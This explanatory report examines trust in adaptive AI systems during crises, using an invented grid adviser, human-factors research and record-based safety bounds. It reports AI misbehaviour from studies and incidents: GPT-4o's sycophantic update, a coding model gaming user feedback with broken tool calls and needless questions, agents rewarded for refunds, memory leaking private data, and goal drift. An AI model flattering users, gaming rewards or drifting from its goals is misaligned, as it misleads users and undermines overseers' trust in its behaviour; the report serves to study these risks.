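# Trusting adaptive AI systems in a crisis, and how a good record affects oversight

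## What trusting a changing AI system in a crisis involves

Many AI systems are adaptive, meaning that their behaviour changes after they enter use. Engineers retrain them on new data or replace them with new versions, and some systems have a memory that carries information from one task to the next. An adaptive system may work well for years before a crisis occurs, which is a rare situation with high stakes, little time and conditions unlike routine operation. Someone then has to decide whether to depend on the system. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have written about that decision for decades, and philosophers have more recently argued about whether "trust" is the right word for it.

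In an invented example, the control room of an electricity grid uses an AI adviser. The adviser has made 10,000 recommendations to the operators, five of them in emergencies, and none has done harm. Engineers retrain it every month on its own logs, and between retrainings it writes notes that it consults later. One evening a sixth emergency begins, of a kind not found in those logs. The adviser recommends cutting power to part of the city to keep the rest of the grid running, and the operator has four minutes to accept or reject the plan. A needless cut could stop lifts, heating and medical equipment in thousands of homes, but wrongly refusing a cut could let the failure spread. The adviser's record is an obvious reason to accept, though judging how strong a reason requires a calculation that comes later in this report.

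### The terms, and how they come apart

From here on, trust means a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would do harm. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust, whatever people feel about it. Reliance is acting on what the system says, or letting it act. Ordinary speech doesn't separate the three, and neither does much research. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research on people and AI systems working together, notes that many studies define or measure trust as reliance or compliance.

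An operator can rely on an adviser without trusting it. The invented operator might have had doubts about the adviser since its last retraining and be unwilling to risk a neighbourhood's power supply on its advice, but accept that advice because she has three minutes left and no plan of her own. In *Trust in automation*, a review that later research still builds on, Lee and See (2004) point out that an operator may also trust a machine and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill also affect what she does, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

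Lee and See treat trust as the attitude in that chain. The definition above describes trust as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. It is also closer to a definition they quote from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The difference matters little for the operator, because both versions separate what she is prepared to do from what she does.

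Deference is narrower than reliance. It means letting the system's judgement replace or outweigh one's own. If the operator has already worked out that the eastern district must lose power, and the adviser's plan is the same, she can accept it without deferring. If she would have cut power to a different district and accepts the plan anyway, she defers. An operator who has no view and adopts the adviser's also defers.

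People's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, and a system's confidence is calibrated when its stated chances of success match the actual chances. If the adviser's confidence is calibrated and it gives each of a hundred plans a 90 per cent chance of success, about ninety of them should work. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

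A person's trust in a machine can be about right on average but wrong in important cases. Lee and See therefore add the idea of specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between the machine's tasks. For example, an operator might trust the adviser with daily load balancing but much less with shutdowns. Trust has temporal specificity when it follows changes in the machine's capability over time or between situations. If an operator made up her mind about the adviser two years ago, her trust has little temporal specificity, which is a bigger problem if the adviser changes every month than if it stays the same.

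Even well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good decision. The National Academies committee reports conflicting results on this and cites Chiou and Lee's (2021) explanation that calibration makes no difference when a person and a machine do well and badly on the same cases. The operator may know that the adviser is weak on new kinds of emergency, but if she is just as weak on them, knowing this does not give her a better option. Chiou and Lee also argue that people can sensibly rely on a machine that is worse than they are at a task if doing so frees their attention for something more important. For example, the operator might let the adviser choose the district while she warns the hospitals.

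Last, oversight is people's ability to notice, question, correct or stop what a system does. The reject button lets the operator stop the plan, but it doesn't help her notice what is wrong with it or let her correct it by asking for a smaller cut. The committee defines directability as the ability to influence what another agent does and to be influenced by it in turn. A choice between accepting and rejecting offers very little of that. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". This is useful, but it means that people rely on trust most when it is hardest to check whether the system deserves it.

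### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort people's grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose, a division they credit to Lee and Moray (1992). Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended.

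The invented adviser's 10,000 recommendations are information about its performance. Information about process might be an engineer's explanation of how the adviser weighs an overloaded line against a hospital's supply, and what happens to that method when several power stations fail together. Information about purpose might be a statement from the manufacturer on whether it built the adviser for emergencies, or built it for routine balancing and added emergencies later. The operator could have a great deal of information about performance and almost none about process or purpose.

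A track record, meaning the observed successes and failures in a system's use, is evidence mainly about performance. Lee and See note that observed performance can also support conclusions about the mechanism behind it, and that understanding the mechanism can support conclusions about what the designers intended. So an operator who watched the adviser handle five emergencies has learned something about its method. How much is uncertain, because quite different methods could produce the same harmless recommendations on ordinary days and diverge only in a strange situation. And a conclusion about the method drawn from last year's emergencies holds tonight only if twelve rounds of retraining have not changed the method.

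Drawing largely on studies of trust between people, Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases but volatile when it has only one. Trust that comes from rules about how things normally go can collapse in an abnormal situation, because the assurances that came with normal operation no longer apply. On this evidence, the operator who trusts the adviser purely for its record might stop trusting it at the first odd sign, even when its plan is sound. People worried about overtrust tend to forget that this would also be a failure.

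People also don't necessarily base their initial trust on a system's record. In a study by Muir and Moray (1996) that Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had high faith in it at first and considered its predictability later. An operator's trust in the grid adviser may come as much from the manufacturer's training day as from the 10,000 recommendations.

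### Whether "trust" suits machines at all

In trust between people, purpose is a matter of goodwill and loyalty. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, so they use the designers' intentions instead. Some philosophers think this substitution shows that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, disputes the 2019 call by the European Commission's expert group on AI for AI that people can and should trust. He finds five elements in trust and grants that AI fits three of them: people can have confidence in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to it. The other two are the possibility of betrayal and a motive of either goodwill towards the person who trusts or commitment to what one owes them. Ryan argues that AI fits neither, because it has no feelings to motivate it and cannot bear responsibility. AI can therefore fail the people who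 use it, as a broken lift can, without betraying them.

On a thinner account of trust, motives do not matter and trusting is a rational prediction. Ryan answers that this account describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him to treat them well, so on the thinner account they can trust him, which seems wrong. Ryan also worries that calling a system trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. He limits his claim to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and he does not deny that people can trust the individuals and organisations behind it. On his view, the grid operator could trust the engineers who retrain the AI adviser but could only rely on the adviser itself.

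*Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, makes the same distinction for clinical systems. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

The opposing view is that these philosophers took a feature of human trust and made it a condition of all trust. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observe that it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer could be yes or no even if the car has no psychology. On their account, something is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to meet its obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designers' intentions. Others come from a history of success. For example, knives have the function of cutting because earlier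 knives cut, which benefited people and helps explain why there are still knives. When the two conflict, the history takes precedence. Simion and Kelp imagine a diagnostic system whose design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours. Although it works exactly as designed, it is less trustworthy than a rival that recognises them, because recognising tumours is what keeps diagnostic systems in use.

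Philosophers responding to the account have argued that a system may reliably fulfil its function and still work against the person who depends on it. A video recommender whose function is to keep people watching is a hard case for the account. A crisis adds another difficulty, because Simion and Kelp tie proper functioning to whatever reliably works in normal conditions, and a new kind of grid emergency may well fall outside those conditions. The adviser could then fully meet their standard without the operator knowing whether to accept its plan.

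Ryan seems right about betrayal, at least as people ordinarily use the word. His point about responsibility matters more, and it doesn't depend on vocabulary, because a power company could blame its adviser for a blackout whether it had called the adviser trustworthy or merely reliable. But without the word "trust", "reliance" has to cover both the operator's willingness to depend on the adviser and the act of accepting its plan, and either can occur without the other. This report therefore keeps "trust" in the thin sense given earlier, which implies neither that the machine has goodwill nor that it could betray anyone. Readers who side with Ryan can read it as "willingness to rely" throughout.

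### What the operator needs to know

The operator in the invented example faces three questions at once: whether the adviser is still the system that earned the record, whether the record covers this emergency, and whether she can still judge the plan for herself. A reassuring answer to one doesn't answer the others. If engineers had never altered the adviser, it would still be the system that earned the record, but it might never have handled an emergency like tonight's. Even if the adviser had handled fifty emergencies just like this one, last month's retraining could have made it less reliable.

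Monthly retraining makes it harder to say whether this is still the same system, because the 10,000 recommendations came from a series of versions. The version on duty tonight has made at most a month's share of them, and quite possibly none of the five that mattered most. Its notes have changed as well. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) makes a similar point about chatbots with memory. A user at the 500th interaction is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at the 10th, partly because of what that user has said to it, and a company can change the underlying model without the user noticing. The paper offers a theoretical framework with no new data, and it is about chatbots rather than control-room systems. It also notes, fairly, that researchers on trust in automation mostly had in mind machines with bounded tasks and outputs that are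 easy to measure. The adviser's task is bounded enough, but the older research did not have to account for a machine that keeps changing as a result of its own history of use.

The adviser's record includes no emergency of this kind. Of its 10,000 recommendations, 9,995 concern ordinary operation, and the other five concern different kinds of emergency. Machine learning specialists use the term "distribution shift" when a system faces situations that differ from those on which its developers trained or tested it. Here the grid changed, so the shift would have occurred even if the adviser had not changed. The National Academies committee discusses much the same thing as "concept drift" and warns that it can damage both trust and the alignment of goals between people and AI systems.

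To judge a plan, the operator needs time, information about it and enough practice. After 10,000 harmless recommendations she may have stopped working out plans of her own, and four minutes is little time to start again. If she cannot judge the plan, her acceptance adds no protection. The people who set how much the adviser may propose and how long an operator has to answer will in effect have made the decision months earlier.

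## How an AI system changes while it is in use

The hypothetical grid adviser is retrained monthly and writes notes in between, but only the retraining changes its weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. An AI system's behavior also depends on its developers' standing instructions, the notes and records that software adds to its input, and any tools it can call. All of these can change while the weights stay the same, so a system that its owner describes as frozen may still be changing.

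Text is also easier to examine than weights. An engineer can open a file of notes or instructions and see which line is new. If she compares two sets of weights, she sees that many numbers have shifted slightly. To find out how those shifts affect the system's behavior in an emergency, she generally has to simulate one.

### Retraining on logs

The adviser's logs record each situation, what the adviser recommended and what happened next. Engineers choose examples from the logs, and training adjusts the adviser's weights to make outputs like the good examples more likely. The engineers know the date of every retraining and can keep the old version for comparison, but the operator sees the same screen as before.

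Some systems generate their own training material. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for cases in which an AI agent's self-improvement changes it in harmful, unintended ways. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with tools.) They ran safety tests on language models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, and every model did worse than before. When they repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps over 200 steps, safety declined gradually. They saw this decline even where the training material contained nothing overtly harmful. After training on tasks built around its own recent failures, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. A short round of safety training afterwards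 raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training.

Most of these tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which grid operators don't send their adviser. The tests are still relevant because they show that training on one kind of task can erode a behaviour that the training examples never involved. The adviser's handling of emergencies could erode in the same way, since a typical month's logs contain no emergencies.

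### Reinforcement from user feedback

A developer can also turn users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or an annoyed follow-up message, into a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of what scores well. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, describes collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with its model and producing a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours. Users don't see how their reactions change the model. The developer can see whether scores rise, but scores measure users' reactions, and users may react well to a wrong answer.

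Models can also learn to score well without being useful. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, Cursor's model learned to issue broken tool calls, which spared it negative scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. If power companies trained a grid adviser in the same way, it might learn to ask for more data whenever a case looked hard. That would delay the operator by a minute, which would matter little on an ordinary day but is a quarter of the time she has in the invented emergency.

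### A new version under the same name

Replacing the model is the most complete change, because all the weights may be different, yet the product often keeps its name. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, the company tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one model. Training begins with examples of ideal answers and continues with reinforcement learning, in which several separately weighted reward signals determine which answers the model learns to favour.

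OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its training data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

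OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The users' approval was weak evidence in retrospect, because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. It was therefore unlikely to reveal that the model pleased people too much.

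The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people who used "GPT-4o" could have encountered the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions and the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives a measurement of how sycophantic the model became.

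A power company could make the same mistake by rewarding its adviser whenever an operator accepts a recommendation. Operators dislike cutting off customers, and on most days they're right to avoid it. An adviser trained on their approval would learn to recommend fewer cuts, and the operators would probably rate it more highly each month until a cut was necessary.

### Memory, notes and tools

Memory changes a system's behaviour without altering its weights. The system stores past exchanges or summaries of them, and when a new task arrives, software adds those that seem relevant to the model's input. These notes are often plain text, so anyone with access can read them, but after a few months there may be thousands to read. A sensible note can also cause harm in a situation its writer never considered.

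Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe an office assistant in a medical practice that has stored notes about one diabetic patient. When another asks about medication, the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply, although nobody has attacked the system and no single step has malfunctioned. To measure how often such failures happen as memory grows, the researchers copied the memory of simulated office assistants after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the same model answered the request safely without memory. Several designs that search widely through past interactions reached violation rates between 0.3 and 0.5 in the two invented offices, while the rate mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 when memory was limited to recent exchanges. These rates are far higher than ordinary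 use would produce because the researchers chose requests that were prone to trouble, but randomly selected requests showed the same upward trend at a lower level.

In another experiment, programming agents that keep notes in ordinary files exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as they added harmless notes about unrelated work. This happened in all seven combinations of model and software platform tested, and none of the agents flagged the problem. The proposed explanation is that safety instructions have less effect when a lot of other text surrounds them, and that routine work with configuration files makes secrets look like ordinary material. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

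Stored preferences can also lead a system to make worse choices. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of users with traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness, then set tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse settings for their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The scenarios were designed to provoke the fault, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than the absolute rates. The grid adviser might have a stored note that operators object to paying for reserve power. The note is useful in routine balancing, but in an emergency it could lead the adviser to set the reserve too low.

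*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can make an agent's notes less accurate, and how a clumsy workaround can become a standard procedure.

Shao and colleagues found large effects from memory alone. They let a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests before this and 54.4 per cent with its own strategies in its input, although its weights had not changed. In a separate simulation of customer service, they tested an agent every ten rounds for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50 and collapsed at round 60, so watching for a gradual decline would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse and received a high rating, after which it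 treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

Some agents also write small programs and keep them as tools for later. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the second was similar but carried a security risk. For instance, an agent might write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive and then use it on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Engineers can read these tools, as they can read notes, but they would find nothing wrong with the code when the agent had used a sound tool carelessly.

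### Instructions and settings

Most systems built on a language model have a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before every conversation. A single edit can alter the system's behaviour for every user at once, again without changing the weights. The developer knows which words have changed, but users often can't see the text.

A developer can know exactly what an AI system's instructions say without knowing how they will affect its behaviour. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made. One was an instruction, added on 16 April, to make the tool less wordy, which LeadDev reports capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. In combination with other changes to the prompt, it made the code the tool wrote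 worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. The other two changes were a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, and a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning mid-session. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model's weights were unaffected throughout.

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March. At first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. The three changes had reached different groups of users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. A power company that buys its AI adviser from a supplier would have much less information for diagnosing such a problem.

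Developers can also change a system's workflow, meaning the order in which it calls its model and combines the answers. Shao and colleagues used software to improve a workflow for coding problems over 20 rounds. The best version generated three answers and combined them in a final step. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, even though the change looks harmless. Shao and colleagues found that the final step could favour a more detailed answer over a safer one.

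### Drift during a long task

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone editing anything, because its earlier actions in a task remain part of its input. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent departs over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by putting four 2024 models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's real goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but it was instructed to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain value. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that value, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

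The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each run with a baseline in which the agent had pursued low emissions from the start. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent after the profit phase, its score for that run was 0.2. A second score measured how much the agent still held in stocks it should have sold. They ran each test with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

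All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, hardly drifted after 64. Across the models, failing to sell the old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell sharply, so length alone could not explain it. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were partly repeating the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

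In an emergency, the grid adviser faces a similar task. After a long period of keeping every district supplied, it must detect that conditions have changed and do something it has hardly ever done. If the stock-trading result applies here, the more likely failure is that it will keep an arrangement it should undo.

Newer models do much better on the original tests. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) exposed several models, mostly from 2025, to 30 quarters of emails and news that pushed them towards the wrong goal, and found almost no drift except in the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a task in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the stock-trading tests. After an update, the new version of an adviser may similarly start work with its predecessor's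 notes and unfinished tasks, so it could behave worse in use than it did in tests that began with a clean history.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and treating the sickest first counted as "drift". Most of the newer models returned to the assigned goal after taking over. A low drift score shows that an agent keeps to its instructions, which may be good or bad in an emergency depending on what those instructions are.

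### Why routine use can make emergency behaviour worse

Adaptive systems learn from, and are judged on, cases that are nearly all routine. Suppose that before installing an update, engineers run the new version on the hypothetical adviser's 10,000 recorded cases. The current version makes minor, harmless errors in 2.0 per cent of the 9,995 routine cases and handles all five emergencies correctly. The update cuts the routine error rate to 1.9 per cent but gets all five emergencies wrong.

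| | Current version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 9,995 routine cases | about 200 | about 190 |
| Errors in 5 emergencies | 0 | 5 |
| All errors | about 200 | about 195 |
| Overall error rate | 2.00% | 1.95% |

The total number of errors falls, so an engineer who looks only at the total will install the update. Any cut of more than about 0.05 percentage points in the routine error rate would lower the total even if the system failed in all five emergencies, because a failed emergency counts the same as a minor error. If a failed emergency is more than twice as bad as a minor error, the update does more harm than good, and an unnecessary blackout is obviously more than twice as bad as a slightly inefficient balancing plan.

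Training can go wrong for the same reason. If it minimises the average error over the logs, the five emergencies get 0.05 per cent of the weight. Engineers can and should give emergencies more weight or report them separately. But they can do this only for emergencies they have records of, and the one the operator faces tonight is of a new kind.

Real systems show milder forms of the same effect. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compares a tool-using system with and without a form of persistent state over 6,000 runs. Success rates were almost identical, between 74.4 and 74.7 per cent, but behaviour shifted by about 5 per cent on average, hardly at all on most tasks and a great deal on a few. These figures are only descriptive, since the paper withdraws its earlier significance test, and a shift in behaviour need not be harmful. In the Claude Code case, The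 Decoder reports that the lower reasoning setting had performed only slightly worse on most tasks in Anthropic's internal tests, but users soon noticed that the tool seemed less intelligent.

Routine success can make an AI agent worse in an emergency by teaching it the wrong habit. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of invented past experiences and a new request. In one medical case, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because calming people down had earned good feedback before. Leading models, including GPT-5, repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the organisation, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the past experiences, none of the models tested did so in any case. The experiences were written to encourage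 this mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would develop such habits through its own use. It does show that past success can lead a model to mishandle an emergency that it would otherwise handle correctly.

### The case for letting a system adapt

If the power company froze its adviser, including its instructions and notes, the advice would be out of date within a few years, because new solar farms and transmission lines would change how power flows through the grid. Freezing would also preserve the adviser's faults. If it had once recommended a dangerous plan and an operator had caught it in time, the frozen adviser would recommend the same plan when the same situation arose again.

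The first half of this argument, that a fixed system gets worse as the world changes, is hard to dispute in principle, but the studies of AI agents described above support it only weakly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran one email assistant with memory and one without on 1,867 real emails from the energy company Enron, covering the 20 months to August 2001, shortly before its collapse. Violations mounted for both assistants, which they attribute to the emails becoming more numerous and more sensitive. The assistant without memory had not changed, so its violations mounted because of its surroundings. However, they plotted a running total, which can't fall, and more emails give an assistant more chances to commit a violation. The result is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it.

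There is better evidence that adaptation improves routine performance. Cursor reports that a code-suggestion model trained on users' responses made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. daily.dev's summary gives smaller gains for the company's larger coding model, with users keeping its edits 2.28 per cent more often and sending 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are the company's figures about its own products, and they concern events that happen constantly and that users judge within seconds, unlike grid emergencies.

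None of these studies tests whether learning from near misses makes a system safer in the next emergency. The closest result is discouraging. The computer-using agent that Shao and colleagues examined became less cautious after training on its own failures. But those were failures to finish tasks, and an agent that trains to finish more tasks may well become less willing to stop. Such training differs from choosing near misses for their danger and training the adviser on the plan that the operator should have received.

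Deliberate correction can repair some of the damage. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. The same approach cut unsafe choices in the 40 test cases from an average of 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Neither improvement fully restored the behaviour the models showed without memory. A power company that wants the benefits of adaptation therefore has to check separately how the system behaves in emergencies after each change, including changes to notes and instructions.

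## How much a record of safe operation proves

The hypothetical grid adviser has made 10,000 recommendations without doing harm. This doesn't show that it never fails, because an adviser that did harm once in every 50,000 recommendations would have the same clean record about four times in five. A clean record can only rule out failure rates high enough that harm would probably have occurred already. The more cases there are, the lower the rates it can rule out, and the operator has 10,000, 400 or five cases, depending on which ones she counts.

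### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the adviser has the same chance, p, of doing harm each time it makes a recommendation. It then has a 1 − p chance of getting through one recommendation safely and a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n in a row. If p were 1 per cent, the adviser would have had practically no chance of 10,000 clean recommendations, so its engineers can dismiss that value. By convention, statisticians dismiss any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

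p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is more than a few dozen, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Cases counted | Number, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Recommendations since the last update | 400 | 0.75% |
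| Emergencies | 5 | 45% |
| Emergencies needed for a 1% bound | 299 | 1% |

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this adviser has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the engineers knew about the adviser before it made any recommendations.

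Getting through five emergencies without harm proves very little about an adviser's safety. An adviser that failed in one emergency out of five would still have about a one in three chance of doing so, and one that failed in one out of ten would have a 59 per cent chance. A longer record would be better evidence, but emergencies are infrequent. If the adviser makes 400 recommendations a month, its record covers 25 months, with an average of one emergency every five months. At that rate, it would take about 125 years to record 299 emergencies, the number it would have to get through without failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 100. Engineers would retrain it about 1,500 times in that period.

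The operator also can't apply the 0.03 per cent bound to emergencies. They make up only 0.05 per cent of the adviser's cases, so an adviser that failed in 60 per cent of them, and never at any other time, would have an overall failure rate of 0.03 per cent. One remedy is to estimate a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, does this. Separate estimates show where the record has gaps, but each one rests on fewer cases.

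### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The bound applies only if every case came from the same system. The notes the adviser has written since its last update have changed it, so even the count of 400 overstates the evidence that it is safe.

The past cases must also be of the same kind as the next one. Strictly speaking, the operator has no past cases of the emergency she faces tonight, and with no cases the bound is 100 per cent. The 45 per cent figure applies only if the five earlier emergencies tested the same abilities as this one. The condition also fails if the system behaves well only when little is at stake.

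The cases must also be independent, so that each one is a fresh test. Recommendations made in the same calm week share the same weather and pattern of demand, so the hundredth may test nothing that the first did not. If every 50 recommendations amounted to one real test, the adviser would have 200 tests and a bound of 1.5 per cent. This problem is easy to exaggerate, however. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, which examines how quickly to expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) treat successive trips as independent and consider this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare.

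Finally, the record includes only the failures that someone notices. If the adviser recommends cutting power to a district and the rest of the grid survives, nobody learns whether it would have survived anyway, so a needless cut can enter the log as a success. An outcome may also have been harmless only because an operator quietly corrected a dangerous plan. If the logs record only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from 10,000 clean cases doubles to 0.06 per cent. Bishop and colleagues observe that safety engineers would normally prefer to count potential accidents, but may have to count only serious ones because those are the ones people report.

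### Discounting the record after an update

When engineers have just retrained the adviser, they could put a number on their doubt about the update. Continuing to count all 10,000 cases would ignore the change, and starting again from zero would throw away evidence about a system that is probably much like the new one.

Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that the update introduced a fault that makes the adviser fail in 1 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two adds 0.05 percentage points to the expected failure rate. This modest doubt about one month's retraining therefore adds more than the entire 0.03 per cent upper bound established by 10,000 clean cases over two years. The two figures total about 0.08 per cent, which is only a rough guide to the scale of the risk because one is an upper bound and the other is an average over possibilities.

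New cases without a failure then reduce the engineers' doubt, by an amount that depends on how often the suspected fault would cause harm in such cases. An adviser with a 1 per cent failure rate would have only a 1.8 per cent chance of making 400 clean recommendations in a row, so after 400 of them the engineers' doubt should fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the fault caused harm only once in a thousand cases, the same 400 would lower their doubt only to 3.4 per cent. If it appeared only in emergencies and none of the 400 was an emergency, their doubt would stay at 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a fault that ruins half of all emergency plans adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk that tonight's plan is ruined.

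Doubts about a system's safety also accumulate with each update. If each monthly update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault, and nobody finds and repairs the faults, there is a 46 per cent chance that the system contains at least one new fault after a year.

The 5 per cent is itself a guess. The engineers could try to estimate the rate from their history of updates, but the same formula would limit what they could conclude. Even if they knew that none of the first 25 updates had introduced a fault, the rate could still be as high as 11 per cent.

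Researchers have worked on more formal ways to carry evidence across a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who use safe operation before a change to support claims about safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. Related work shows that earlier operation can strengthen such claims when there is little data from after the change. The assumption is demanding, since OpenAI thought its sycophantic GPT-4o update was an improvement too.

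### Reliability too high to test

The invented adviser's main difficulty is that emergencies are rare. Other systems operate for many hours, but their safety requirements are too strict for any feasible amount of operation to prove they are met. Civil aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of an aircraft type. Bishop and colleagues explain that this means a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

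Some safety-critical systems are required to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that a team might well write software that meets this requirement but could not show that it had. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the requirement had prompted their argument. Software a thousand times worse would fail about once in a million hours, so it would very probably pass a test of 10,000 hours, and testers who saw a clean result couldn't tell it from software that met the requirement.

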